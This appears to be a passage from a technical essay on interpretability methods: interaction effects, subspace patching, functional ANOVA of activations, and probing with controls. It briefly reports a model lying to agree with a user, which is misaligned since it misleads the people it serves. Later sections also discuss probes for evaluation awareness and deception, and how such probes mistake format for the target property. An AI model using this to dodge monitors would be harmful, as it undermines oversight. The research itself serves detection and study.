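Additivity alone is weak evidence that researchers have found the right units. Axes that remove interactions on one prompt may not remove them on another. Any polynomial can be written as a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, given enough directions, but the directions may then outnumber the original variables, so an experimenter can't set them all independently. New coordinates can also require unusual inputs. Suppose x and y are always 0 or 1, and the new coordinates are u = x + y and v = x − y. A two-by-two experiment that sets u and v each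 to 0 or 2 includes the (x, y) states (2, 0) and (1, −1), which never occur.

Sparse features don't necessarily remove interactions. In Kamath and colleagues' account of attention, every term is a product of two such features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests circuits of individual neurons by mean-ablating everything else. This shows whether a small set of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether their effects add. To test additivity, researchers would have to ablate the neurons or features separately and together.

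### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers can also define a new unit by searching a component's activations for a direction that has the desired effect when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Patching either one from A into B has no effect on the output. Patching along the diagonal between them, so that B's projection on the diagonal matches A's, moves B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Neither prompt produces this activation, and its dormant coordinate is now active, so the output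 can change. Patching both coordinates would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small. They searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction encoding which name comes first in an IOI prompt. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, patching reduced the difference by only 13.5%.

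A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the Name Movers' queries cannot read. They therefore recommend further evidence that the model uses the direction, rather than rejecting subspace patching. An interaction between learned directions needs the same evidence, because the search for those directions could have created the interaction or its absence.

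### Stating an interaction claim

An interaction claim has to specify the model, the prompts, the components, their values in all four cells, and the outcome, including how the researcher averages it. For example, Induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6 in GPT-2 small have an interaction of 0.50 logits when the outcome is the average logit difference on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI prompts and both heads' replacement activations come from prompts with three new names. Each head still helps when the other is patched, so the interaction is removable. One head matters less without the other when the outcome is measured in logits, but this may not hold for probabilities.

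## Dividing the variance of a model's internal representations

The outcome in an interaction claim can be a whole vector of activations instead of a single score such as the logit difference. The factors are features of the prompt, and an analysis of variance shows how much of the variation in the vector depends on each feature alone and how much on combinations of features. The researcher only has to run the model and record its activations. But without an intervention, finding that a feature or combination accounts for a large share of the variance is weak evidence that the model uses that information.

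### Functional ANOVA for a vector

Suppose a prompt has three blanks, A, B and C, and a researcher runs the model on every combination of words that can fill them. Let φ(A, B, C) be the residual stream at the last token. *Functional ANOVA*, which goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, writes each of these vectors as a sum:

φ(A, B, C) = μ + hA + hB + hC + hAB + hBC + hCA + hABC

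- μ is the average of φ over all the prompts.
- hA is the average over the prompts with a particular word in A, minus μ.
- hAB is the average over the prompts with a particular pair of words in A and B, minus μ, hA and hB.
- hABC is whatever remains.

The other terms follow the same pattern. With K variables there are 2^K terms, one for each subset of the variables, and the equation is exact because the last term is the remainder after subtracting all the others.

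On a balanced grid, where every combination occurs equally often, each term except μ averages to zero over any one of its variables. This makes different terms orthogonal on average. For any two terms, at least one includes a variable that the other lacks. As that variable changes, the term without it stays constant and the term with it averages to zero, so their dot product also averages to zero. The squared lengths therefore add up:

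mean of |φ − μ|² = mean of |hA|² + mean of |hB|² + … + mean of |hABC|²

Dividing each term on the right by the total on the left gives its share of the variance.

In a small example, two variables, A and B, are each 0 or 1, and a vector has two coordinates. The first coordinate is 4 if A is 1 and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. The mean vector over the four combinations of A and B is (2, 1).

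| A | B | φ | hA | hB | hAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The mean squared lengths of the terms for A, B and their interaction are 4, 0 and 1, so the terms account for 80%, 0% and 20% of the variance. If later layers use only the second coordinate, the A term has no effect on the output, even though it accounts for 80% of the variance.

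A variable with no share of its own can still matter through an interaction, as B does here. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) gives a standard test function with the same property, sin(x1) + 7 sin²(x2) + 0.1 x3⁴ sin(x1). The share of x3 alone is zero because sin(x1) averages to zero, but the interaction of x1 and x3 accounts for 24% of the variance.

### Correlated inputs and large grids

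Borgonovo and colleagues (2021) point out that the shares add up neatly only if the inputs are independent and have a single agreed distribution. Suppose the output is x + y, and each input has a variance of 1. If the inputs are independent, the total variance is 2 and each accounts for half. If their correlation is 0.5, the total is 3, and the extra 1 comes from x and y jointly.

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker extended the decomposition to correlated inputs by relaxing the orthogonality condition so that each term must be orthogonal only to terms whose variables it includes. For example, hAB must be orthogonal to hA, but hA and hB can be correlated. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two mild conditions, which rule out, for example, an input that is a perfect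 function of the others. The shares can still be hard to interpret. Chastaing and colleagues note in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) that an input can appear to affect the output only because it is strongly correlated with another input.

Features of ordinary text are nearly always correlated. Researchers can avoid this by writing a prompt for every combination of words that could fill a template's blanks, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of blanks. With 12 possible words per blank, three blanks require 1,728 prompts, four require 20,736 and five require 248,832.

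### Three months and an answer

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used a full grid of this kind to study how language models infer a relation and apply it. In one of their prompts, a conference is "scheduled between January 13 and March 13", and the model has to complete a second interval of the same length that starts on May 13. The answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is

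D = C + B − A

counting round the year. The prompt never states the gap, B − A, so the model has to infer it.

In the balanced grid, if A is fixed at January, say, and B runs through all twelve months, the gap takes every value once. The same holds if B is fixed and A varies. Any part of the activation that depends only on the gap therefore has the same average for every A and for every B, so it belongs entirely to hAB. (With two levels instead of twelve, this is the XOR rule, whose main effects are zero.) With any two of the months fixed, the answer takes every value as the third varies, so any part that depends only on the answer belongs to hABC.

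Arora and colleagues' main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. They ran ten versions of the grid with different names, dates and words for "conference". When the three months were all different, the model ranked the right answer first on 62% of prompts and in its top three on 85%. Three months chosen at random would include the right answer 25% of the time.

To measure how well the gap organises hAB, they averaged the vectors for all pairs with the same gap and calculated what fraction of the term's variance these averages kept. The figure would be 1 if hAB depended only on the gap, and about 0.09 for a random term. For hABC and the answer, the chance level is 0.008.

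The gap organised hAB strongly from the early layers onwards. hAB's share of the variance peaked at layer 15 and began to fall at layers 17 and 18, where hABC's share rose sharply. At the same depth, the answer began to organise hABC, which had shown no visible structure before. The model therefore seems to represent the gap first and the answer a few layers later.

The other two pairs complicate this account. Before layer 17, hBC was strongly organised by C − B and hCA by A − C, although the model doesn't need either difference. Arora and colleagues also ran control prompts that either listed three months and asked only for the second, or asked only for the month after C. The pairwise terms were still organised by differences, though their shares of the variance were small, so apparently this structure can arise just because the months appear together. The three-way term remained close to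 zero in these controls, so its organisation by the answer does depend on the task.

### Removing, isolating and steering the terms

Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model uses each term. They subtracted the term from the last token's activation at one layer and let the model continue. In a second experiment, they kept only the term and the mean, μ.

| Term | Removing it | Keeping only it and the mean |
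|---|---|---|
| hAB | Accuracy falls most at layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls |
| hBC | Little effect at any layer | Accuracy falls from layer 15 |
| hCA | Little effect at any layer | Accuracy falls from layer 15 |
| hABC | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 | No better than the mean alone before layer 17, and better than the unmodified model afterwards |

The comparison with the mean alone is necessary because the intervention changes only the last token at one layer. Later layers can recover the lost information from other tokens, so accuracy can stay high after an early intervention even if the remaining term is useless.

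The terms hBC and hCA are therefore well organised but have no causal effect. Removing a term from the full activation measures its effect when the other terms are present, and keeping only that term measures its effect when they are absent, much like noising and denoising. A backup elsewhere in the activation could hide a term's importance in the first test but not in the second.

The improvement over the unmodified model was unexpected. Arora and colleagues suggest that the discarded terms interfere with the computation in the last few layers.

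To check whether the model uses the organisation by gap, and not only other information in the same term, they tried to change the gap by taking the average hAB vector for a gap of, say, 6, subtracting the average for a gap of 2 and adding the result to the activation. If the model uses the gap information in this term, its answer should move forward by four months. This steering worked at about layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, steering with the corresponding vectors for the answer worked instead.

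The hABC term also depends on the earlier hAB term. When the team removed hAB at layer 15 and recalculated the decomposition at every later layer, hABC no longer rose at layer 18. It became slightly organised by the answer in later layers, but its share of the variance stayed far below normal.

The same sequence appeared in all seven models tested, which ranged from 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months. The change was more gradual in the two Gemma models. Some of the representation is shared between subjects. Replacing hAB in the month prompts with the matching vectors from prompts about hours restored much of the accuracy lost when hAB was removed. The three-way term transferred less reliably unless the team first rotated one subject's vectors to align with the other's.

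### Words and word classes

Researchers can also decompose activations from ordinary text if they first average over the contexts in which a word appears. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou et al., 2026) used this method to address an old question in linguistics. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. A speaker might represent the verb as a combination of "walk" and verbs in general, or might also store something specific to "walk" as a verb.

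They chose 78 English word forms that appeared at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a collection of annotated texts. For each word i and class c, they averaged the model's hidden states and divided the result into

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where α is the word's effect, β is the class's effect and γ is their interaction. They also compared subjects with objects, using 49 nouns.

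The averages are noisy, because a typical word had only 18 uses in each class. Noise adds to the squared length of an estimate, and the interaction is a remainder, so it would appear to exist even if it didn't. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the uses of each word into two halves, estimated γ separately in each and took the dot product of the two estimates. If e1 and e2 are the errors in the two halves,

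mean of (γ + e1) · (γ + e2) = |γ|²

because the errors are independent and average to zero. They tested the correction on artificial data with a true interaction share of 10%. Even when the variance between contexts was 50 times the variance between words and classes, the median estimate was 10.0%.

The table gives the results for nouns and verbs at the deepest layer. The three middle columns break down the variation among the word-and-class averages, and the last column gives the interaction as a percentage of all the variation among individual tokens.

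| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Interaction, of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.7% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 6.8% |

The interaction was larger than the class effect in every model, although it was below 1% before the first layer. For subjects and objects it reached only about 5% to 9%. The context in which the word appeared accounted for 56% to 72% of the variation between individual tokens.

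The interaction was about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the BabyLM models. The Pythia models were trained on about 100 times as much text, but the two families also differ in architecture and in the kind of text, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

Nouns and verbs also tend to follow different words, which could create an apparent interaction. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the hidden state of the preceding word, using a linear map fitted to other words. The predictions accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction.

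They then tested whether a probe could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses after they removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. In the largest Pythia model, the probe was right 94% of the time for nouns and verbs, and 84% for subjects and objects. The BabyLM figures were 90% and 80%, and shuffled labels gave about 50%. With only two classes, the interaction for "walk" as a noun is exactly the opposite of the interaction for "walk" as a verb, so any interaction must contain class information. The probe's accuracy shows that the difference is also large enough to recognise in single uses of a word, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the difference.

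The interaction also shared directions with the word and class effects. For nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of the interaction lay within the directions spanned by those effects, compared with 2% to 6% by chance. This is possible because ANOVA terms are orthogonal on average over the grid, so two terms can vary along the same direction if their signs don't match consistently. Because several terms may vary along one direction, removing that direction from the residual stream is not the same as removing an ANOVA term.

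### An interaction without one in the data

Houghton and colleagues ran a control that weakens the inference that the models learned something specific to "walk" as a verb because English treats it differently from other verbs. They made up languages in which the next word depended on a word, a class and a context, and trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict that next word. In some of these languages, the word and the class had purely additive effects on the logits.

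Networks with ReLU units still had a statistically detectable interaction in their hidden layer in 45% of runs on these languages. The method's false-positive rate was close to the nominal 5% on artificial representations with no interaction, so the networks did contain interactions that were absent from the data. A ReLU unit applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs, so the effect of the word on the unit can depend on the class. The output weights can then cancel the interaction before it reaches the logits. Networks with linear units can't produce an interaction from additive inputs.

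These interactions were small, with a median share of 0.56% in the widest networks. The language models' shares for nouns and verbs were roughly 18 to 45 times as large, so this effect is unlikely to explain all of the interaction in the language models. But a network with one hidden layer is a poor guide to how much interaction 12 or 24 transformer layers could create. A better control would train transformers of the same size on an additive language. Until someone does this, finding an interaction in a language model doesn't establish that its training text contained one.

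### Lewontin's argument

The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that an analysis assigns to genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that because IQ scores are highly heritable, the average difference between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. The geneticist Richard Lewontin responded in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), which criticized the general practice of using variance shares to measure causes. He noted that a trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely when the environment does, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

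His argument begins with single cases. If two people lay bricks, we can measure each one's contribution to the wall by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. When causes interact, we can't assign each a fraction of the result. Likewise, we can't attribute a fraction of the answer "July" to March. Functional ANOVA is consistent with this, since it puts everything that depends only on the answer into the three-way term.

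Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts much of Lewontin's critique but thinks we can measure the strength of a cause in a single case if we state what we are comparing it with:

strength of C = E(C1 and W) − E(C0 and W)

Here E is the effect, C1 is the actual cause, C0 is a stated alternative and W is the background, which is held fixed. Changing March to April, with the other two months fixed, moves the answer from July to August. This is a simple effect, and a different alternative or background could give a different result.

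Lewontin's next premise is that ANOVA divides deviations from a population's mean, not the trait itself. A gene that everyone shares contributes nothing to the variance, however important it is. In the month experiment, the equivalent of such a gene is the mean, μ, which contains whatever all the prompts have in common, perhaps including the fact that the next word should be a month. μ contributes nothing to the variance by definition, but Arora and colleagues kept it in every test.

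He then argues that the analysis is *local*, meaning that its result depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose one variety of plant grows taller in cold weather and another in hot weather. A sample from mostly cold places will show a strong effect of variety and little interaction, although over the whole range of temperatures the varieties may be equally tall on average and variety may interact strongly with temperature. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) states the same dependence mathematically. The decomposition is unique only after the analyst chooses a distribution for the inputs. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, points out that it isn't clear which distribution should be the standard.

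In the month experiment, if C were May in every prompt, the part of the activation that depends on the answer would move from the three-way term to hAB. If A were also January in every prompt, that part would become a main effect of B, even though the model would be doing the same computation in each case. Likewise, Houghton and colleagues' shares are for 78 words that are common as both nouns and verbs, and another selection could give different shares.

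Removing a source of variation doesn't always reduce the total variance. Suppose a component's output is x × y, where x is −1 or 1, y is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The variance is 0.5. Holding y at 1 raises it to 1, and holding y at 0 lowers it to 0. So a variable's share of the variance doesn't predict how the total would change if a researcher fixed that variable.

Lewontin made an exception for additive causes. If the effects of genes and environment add, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. He thought researchers too often assumed additivity because it was simple, or because they had found little interaction in a narrow range of environments. Researchers also commonly defend the additive model as the first step of a Taylor series. Lewontin replied that this approximation is reliable only near the point of expansion, which is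 also the limitation of attribution patching.

But variance shares can mislead even when the effects add perfectly. Northcott gives made-up heights for plants of three breeds grown with three fertilizers, with no interaction between breed and fertilizer. The sum of squares is 5,400 for fertilizer and 150 for breed, so ANOVA ranks fertilizer as far more important. Yet a farmer might have to choose between using slightly more of the expensive fertilizer, which would add 3 units to the average height, and planting only the best breed, which would add 5. The ranking doesn't reflect breed's advantage here because variance shares depend on how widely the fertilizers and breeds in the sample differ, not on the changes available to the farmer.

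Lewontin went too far in concluding that variance components are "useless quantities". Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with his main points but argues that a share of variance is a meaningful fact about a particular population, and can be useful to anyone who treats it as such. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, attributes part of the wider dispute over heritability to different concepts of genetic causation.

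### What the interventions add

The month experiment supports Freese's more moderate position. The shares of hAB and hABC changed at the same layers where the model stopped depending on one and started depending on the other, so a researcher could have worked out where to intervene from the shares alone.

The two terms that didn't matter, hBC and hCA, are better evidence against relying on a term's organisation than against relying on its share of the variance. The term that did matter, hAB, was also the largest at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B in one version of the prompts. The average length of the hAB vectors for different months ranged from 2.3 to 5.9, depending on the gap, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 for hBC and 1.2 to 3.2 for hCA.

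In the later layers, keeping only μ and hABC gave better accuracy than keeping the whole activation. So the model could do this task without the variation in the other six terms at that position, however large their shares of the variance were. This result is harder to reconcile with reading the shares as measures of causal importance.

The removal experiments follow Northcott's formula, where C1 is the activation with the term, C0 is the activation without it, and W is the rest of the activation. The results are still local, because Arora and colleagues calculated each term from a particular set of prompts, and an activation with one term missing may be unlike any the model normally produces. Steering partly avoids the second problem because it replaces one gap with another instead of leaving none. The transfer from hours to months also shows that the role of hAB isn't limited to one set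 of prompts.

Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction's share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points when they measured it in the logits instead of the last hidden layer, so at least some of the interaction reaches the output. They didn't intervene on their models to find out whether the models use it. A researcher could do so by taking sentences with "walk" as a verb, replacing the verb's interaction vector with the noun's, and measuring whether the model's predictions of the following words get worse.

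## Probing as a factorial experiment

Analysis of variance uses properties of the prompt to explain variation in the activations, whereas a probe uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe classifies new prompts correctly, researchers usually conclude that the model represents that property.

The same accuracy can have other causes. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using activations that only identify the words. The property may be correlated with another feature of the prompts, such as their format, and the probe may detect that feature instead. The accuracy may also depend on the layer, wording or fitting method that the researcher happened to choose.

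### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the problem with parts of speech. A probe could score well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without detecting its role in the sentence. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A second probe learns these labels, and the *selectivity* is

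selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The control condition uses the same activations and type of probe but lacks the property. If selectivity is low, the property may still be present, but the probe's accuracy is poor evidence for it.

A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties that depend more on context than on the word itself, because fixed random labels were easier to decode than the real ones. On another set of tasks, where the test data contained only word sequences absent from the training data, the control probe did worse than predicting the mean, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the control is irrelevant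 to its study of character counting, which has no word-to-label mapping to memorise.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, much as an agricultural experimenter randomises treatments within each block of land. The probes are scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

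Another control condition fits the probes to a model with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and got AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. With the trained weights, every probe scored 1.0.

### Baselines as covariates

*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the activations improve a prediction that already uses baseline information. The baseline is a *covariate*, a variable that the analysis adjusts for because the experiment did not hold it constant.

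The size of the improvement also depends on how much there is to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. When the studies became noisier, the largest gain in R² available from the input fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The probe captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so its smaller gain does not by itself show that the representation had deteriorated.

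Garg also compared published probing results, including the five below, with predictions from simple descriptions of the input:

| Claim | Prediction from the input | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 represents where places in New York City are | R² 0.33 | R² 0.22 and 0.36 in two models |
| A model trained on Othello moves represents each square as black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
| The same model represents each square as mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% |
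| Llama-2-Chat represents a user's age, gender, education and status | 92% to 98% | 94% to 98% |
| Truth probes fitted on number comparisons work on translations | 49% | 97% |

The Othello baseline used only which player had placed each disc and ignored later flips. The third and fifth rows therefore show information that the simple baseline can't supply. The model may well represent user attributes, but that result is inconclusive because the conversations were written to reveal them.

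### Erasing the property

In *amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers erase a property from the activations and test whether the model's behaviour changes. This is an intervention, so it can provide evidence that the model uses the property. Many studies erase only the direction the probe found.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that erasing the direction a probe uses usually leaves the property in place. In every case tested, a new probe fitted after the erasure matched the original probe's accuracy. Suppose an activation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Erasing that coordinate gives (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. The model's accuracy may collapse if later layers use the first coordinate, or stay the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

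Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Relative accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions were removed. This method covers only information that a linear probe can find, and it doesn't separate correlated properties. If all the test questions in a dataset are multiple-choice, erasing what distinguishes them from ordinary requests may also erase information about their format.

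### Crossing context and format

Researchers have used probes to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. They usually compare benchmark questions with user messages, which differ in both context (evaluation or deployment) and format, so the two factors are aliased. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) added the two missing combinations by rewriting user messages as benchmark questions and using opening lines from a dialogue test set as informal evaluation prompts.

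The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation. The standard probe was fitted on the usual two cells, and the crossed probe on all four. The last three rows are calculated from the first four.

| | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, informal | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
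| Deployment, informal | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Main effect of context | 2.2 | 95.7 |
| Main effect of format | 96.7 | 2.9 |
| Interaction | 4.3 | −8.7 |

The standard probe detects format almost exclusively. Fitting on equal numbers of examples from all four cells prevents this, because a probe that used only format would then be right just half the time.

Crossing separates only the properties that the researcher includes as factors. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user messages, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the crossed probe may distinguish ShareGPT messages from other text. One cell also uses opening lines of dialogue as evaluation prompts. Devbunova calls this cell an approximation, since nothing in such a line necessarily marks it as a test.

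### Unique and shared variance

Researchers can't always balance their prompts, especially if they use existing text. Suppose a collection of 100 prompts has 45 evaluations in benchmark format, 45 deployments in informal format, 5 evaluations in informal format and 5 deployments in benchmark format. The correlation between context and format is then 0.8, and a probe that detected only format would classify context correctly 90% of the time.

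Let c be +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, and let f be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for informal. A researcher measures a score in the activations and calculates how much of its variance c and f predict, separately and together. The variance *unique* to c is the amount c and f predict together minus the amount f predicts alone. The *shared* variance is the sum of the amounts each predicts alone minus the amount they predict together.

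| Score | c alone | f alone | Both | Unique to c | Unique to f | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + f | 90% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| c | 100% | 64% | 100% | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| c − f | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% | −80% |

The size of the shared part doesn't show how to divide it between the two properties. They have equal effects on the score in the first row, while format has no effect in the second, where the shared part is still large. If the researcher adds the properties one at a time, whichever comes first gets all of the shared variance. In the third row the shared part is negative, so it can't be a portion of the variance. In a balanced set it would be zero for all three scores.

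More prompts of the same kind would make the estimates of the unique parts more precise but would not change the size of the shared part. Conditional probing avoids this problem by reporting only the unique gain, which in effect assigns all the shared variance to the baseline. This is cautious, but it can hide a real representation.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) similarly recommends removing from the activations whatever format predicts, then fitting the probe to the remainder. In its data, input format alone perfectly separated the types of reasoning. When the two are perfectly confounded, the part unique to reasoning type is zero, whatever the model represents. The paper therefore also recommends new benchmarks in which all types of reasoning share one format.

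### "One direction for truth" as a no-interaction claim

Suppose a set of statements crosses truth with polarity, so that some true and some false statements contain "not". Let t be +1 for true and −1 for false, and let p be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The average activation in each of the four cells is

h = μ + t·v + p·u + t·p·w

The difference between true and false statements is 2(v + w) if they are affirmative and 2(v − w) if they are negated. If there is no interaction, w is zero and the same direction separates true from false in both cases. The claim that the model has one truth direction is slightly weaker than the claim that there is no interaction, because it also allows an interaction that changes the length of the difference but not its direction. The polarity effect, u, shifts true and false statements equally, so it can make a probe's threshold wrong in a new context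 but doesn't change the AUROC within that context.

If w is longer than v, the two directions point more than 90 degrees apart. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked nearly all false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

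The product t·p offers a possible explanation. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia", so it indicates whether the city is in the country. An early layer could represent this information before the model combines it with "not" to work out whether the statement is true.

The variance follows the same sequence. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with polarity accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and a general direction that works for both polarities accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. An earlier study analysed only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think layer 12 is a transitional stage between the two patterns.

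### Fitting in one cell and scoring in the others

To test whether a property has the same direction across contexts, researchers fit a probe in one context and score it in all the others. Poor transfer has several possible causes, so they should also fit a new probe in each context to check that the property is detectable there.

Recent results for truth and correctness are mixed. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so there may still have been a substantial interaction in the larger model. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe fitted on counting constraints over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 when tested with five cities, while a probe fitted on the harder task reached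 0.82. Asking the model to judge correctness also rotated the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes mostly kept working when the register changed, but not when statements were negated or the corpus changed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found transfer only within clusters of related tasks, such as factual recall. A transfer test can leave out the factor most likely to matter. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history. It did not test transfer to another format, although the probe may have learned the surface structure of the responses.

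Failed transfer doesn't prove that the contexts have nothing in common. A probe fitted on affirmative statements finds v + w, which can fail on negated ones even though v would work on both. With equal numbers in each cell, averaging the two truth differences cancels w and leaves 2v. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) when the model lied to agree with a user or because the user had asked it to. Yet a single probe fitted on all the domains together did well on each of them.

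Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. Joint fitting alone is weak evidence for a general direction, because if one domain used the first coordinate and another used the second, a probe that summed the coordinates could classify both without any shared representation. Fitting the probe without one domain and then testing it on that domain would be stricter. The steering results are also a reason for caution, because domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced its performance.

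The contexts can also be different wordings of one contrast. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) crossed six evaluation framings with six deployment framings around identical tasks to get 36 directions for evaluation awareness. Only 27.3% of the variance among the directions was common to all the framings. Directions from different framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same framing with different tasks.

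### Testing the analyst's choices

Researchers can treat their choices as factors by fitting probes under many combinations of them and analysing the variance in accuracy. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, did this with 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from those under a deceptive one. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% combines the interactions with error, so these figures don't measure how much the best layer depends on the instructions.

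Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, estimated the interactions as well. They looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, then used it to choose the correct program from four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. They crossed seven choices:

- two construction methods, which use either the average difference between correct and incorrect programs (*mean difference*) or the direction in which the pairwise differences vary most (principal component analysis, PCA)
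- two read-out locations, the last token or the average over the response
- three framings for fitting, which show only the task and code (neutral), ask about correctness (concept), or instruct the model to write a correct or incorrect program (function)
- two framings for testing, neutral or concept
- three sources of fitting data
- two benchmarks, HumanEval, with 164 short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks that use external libraries
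- four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

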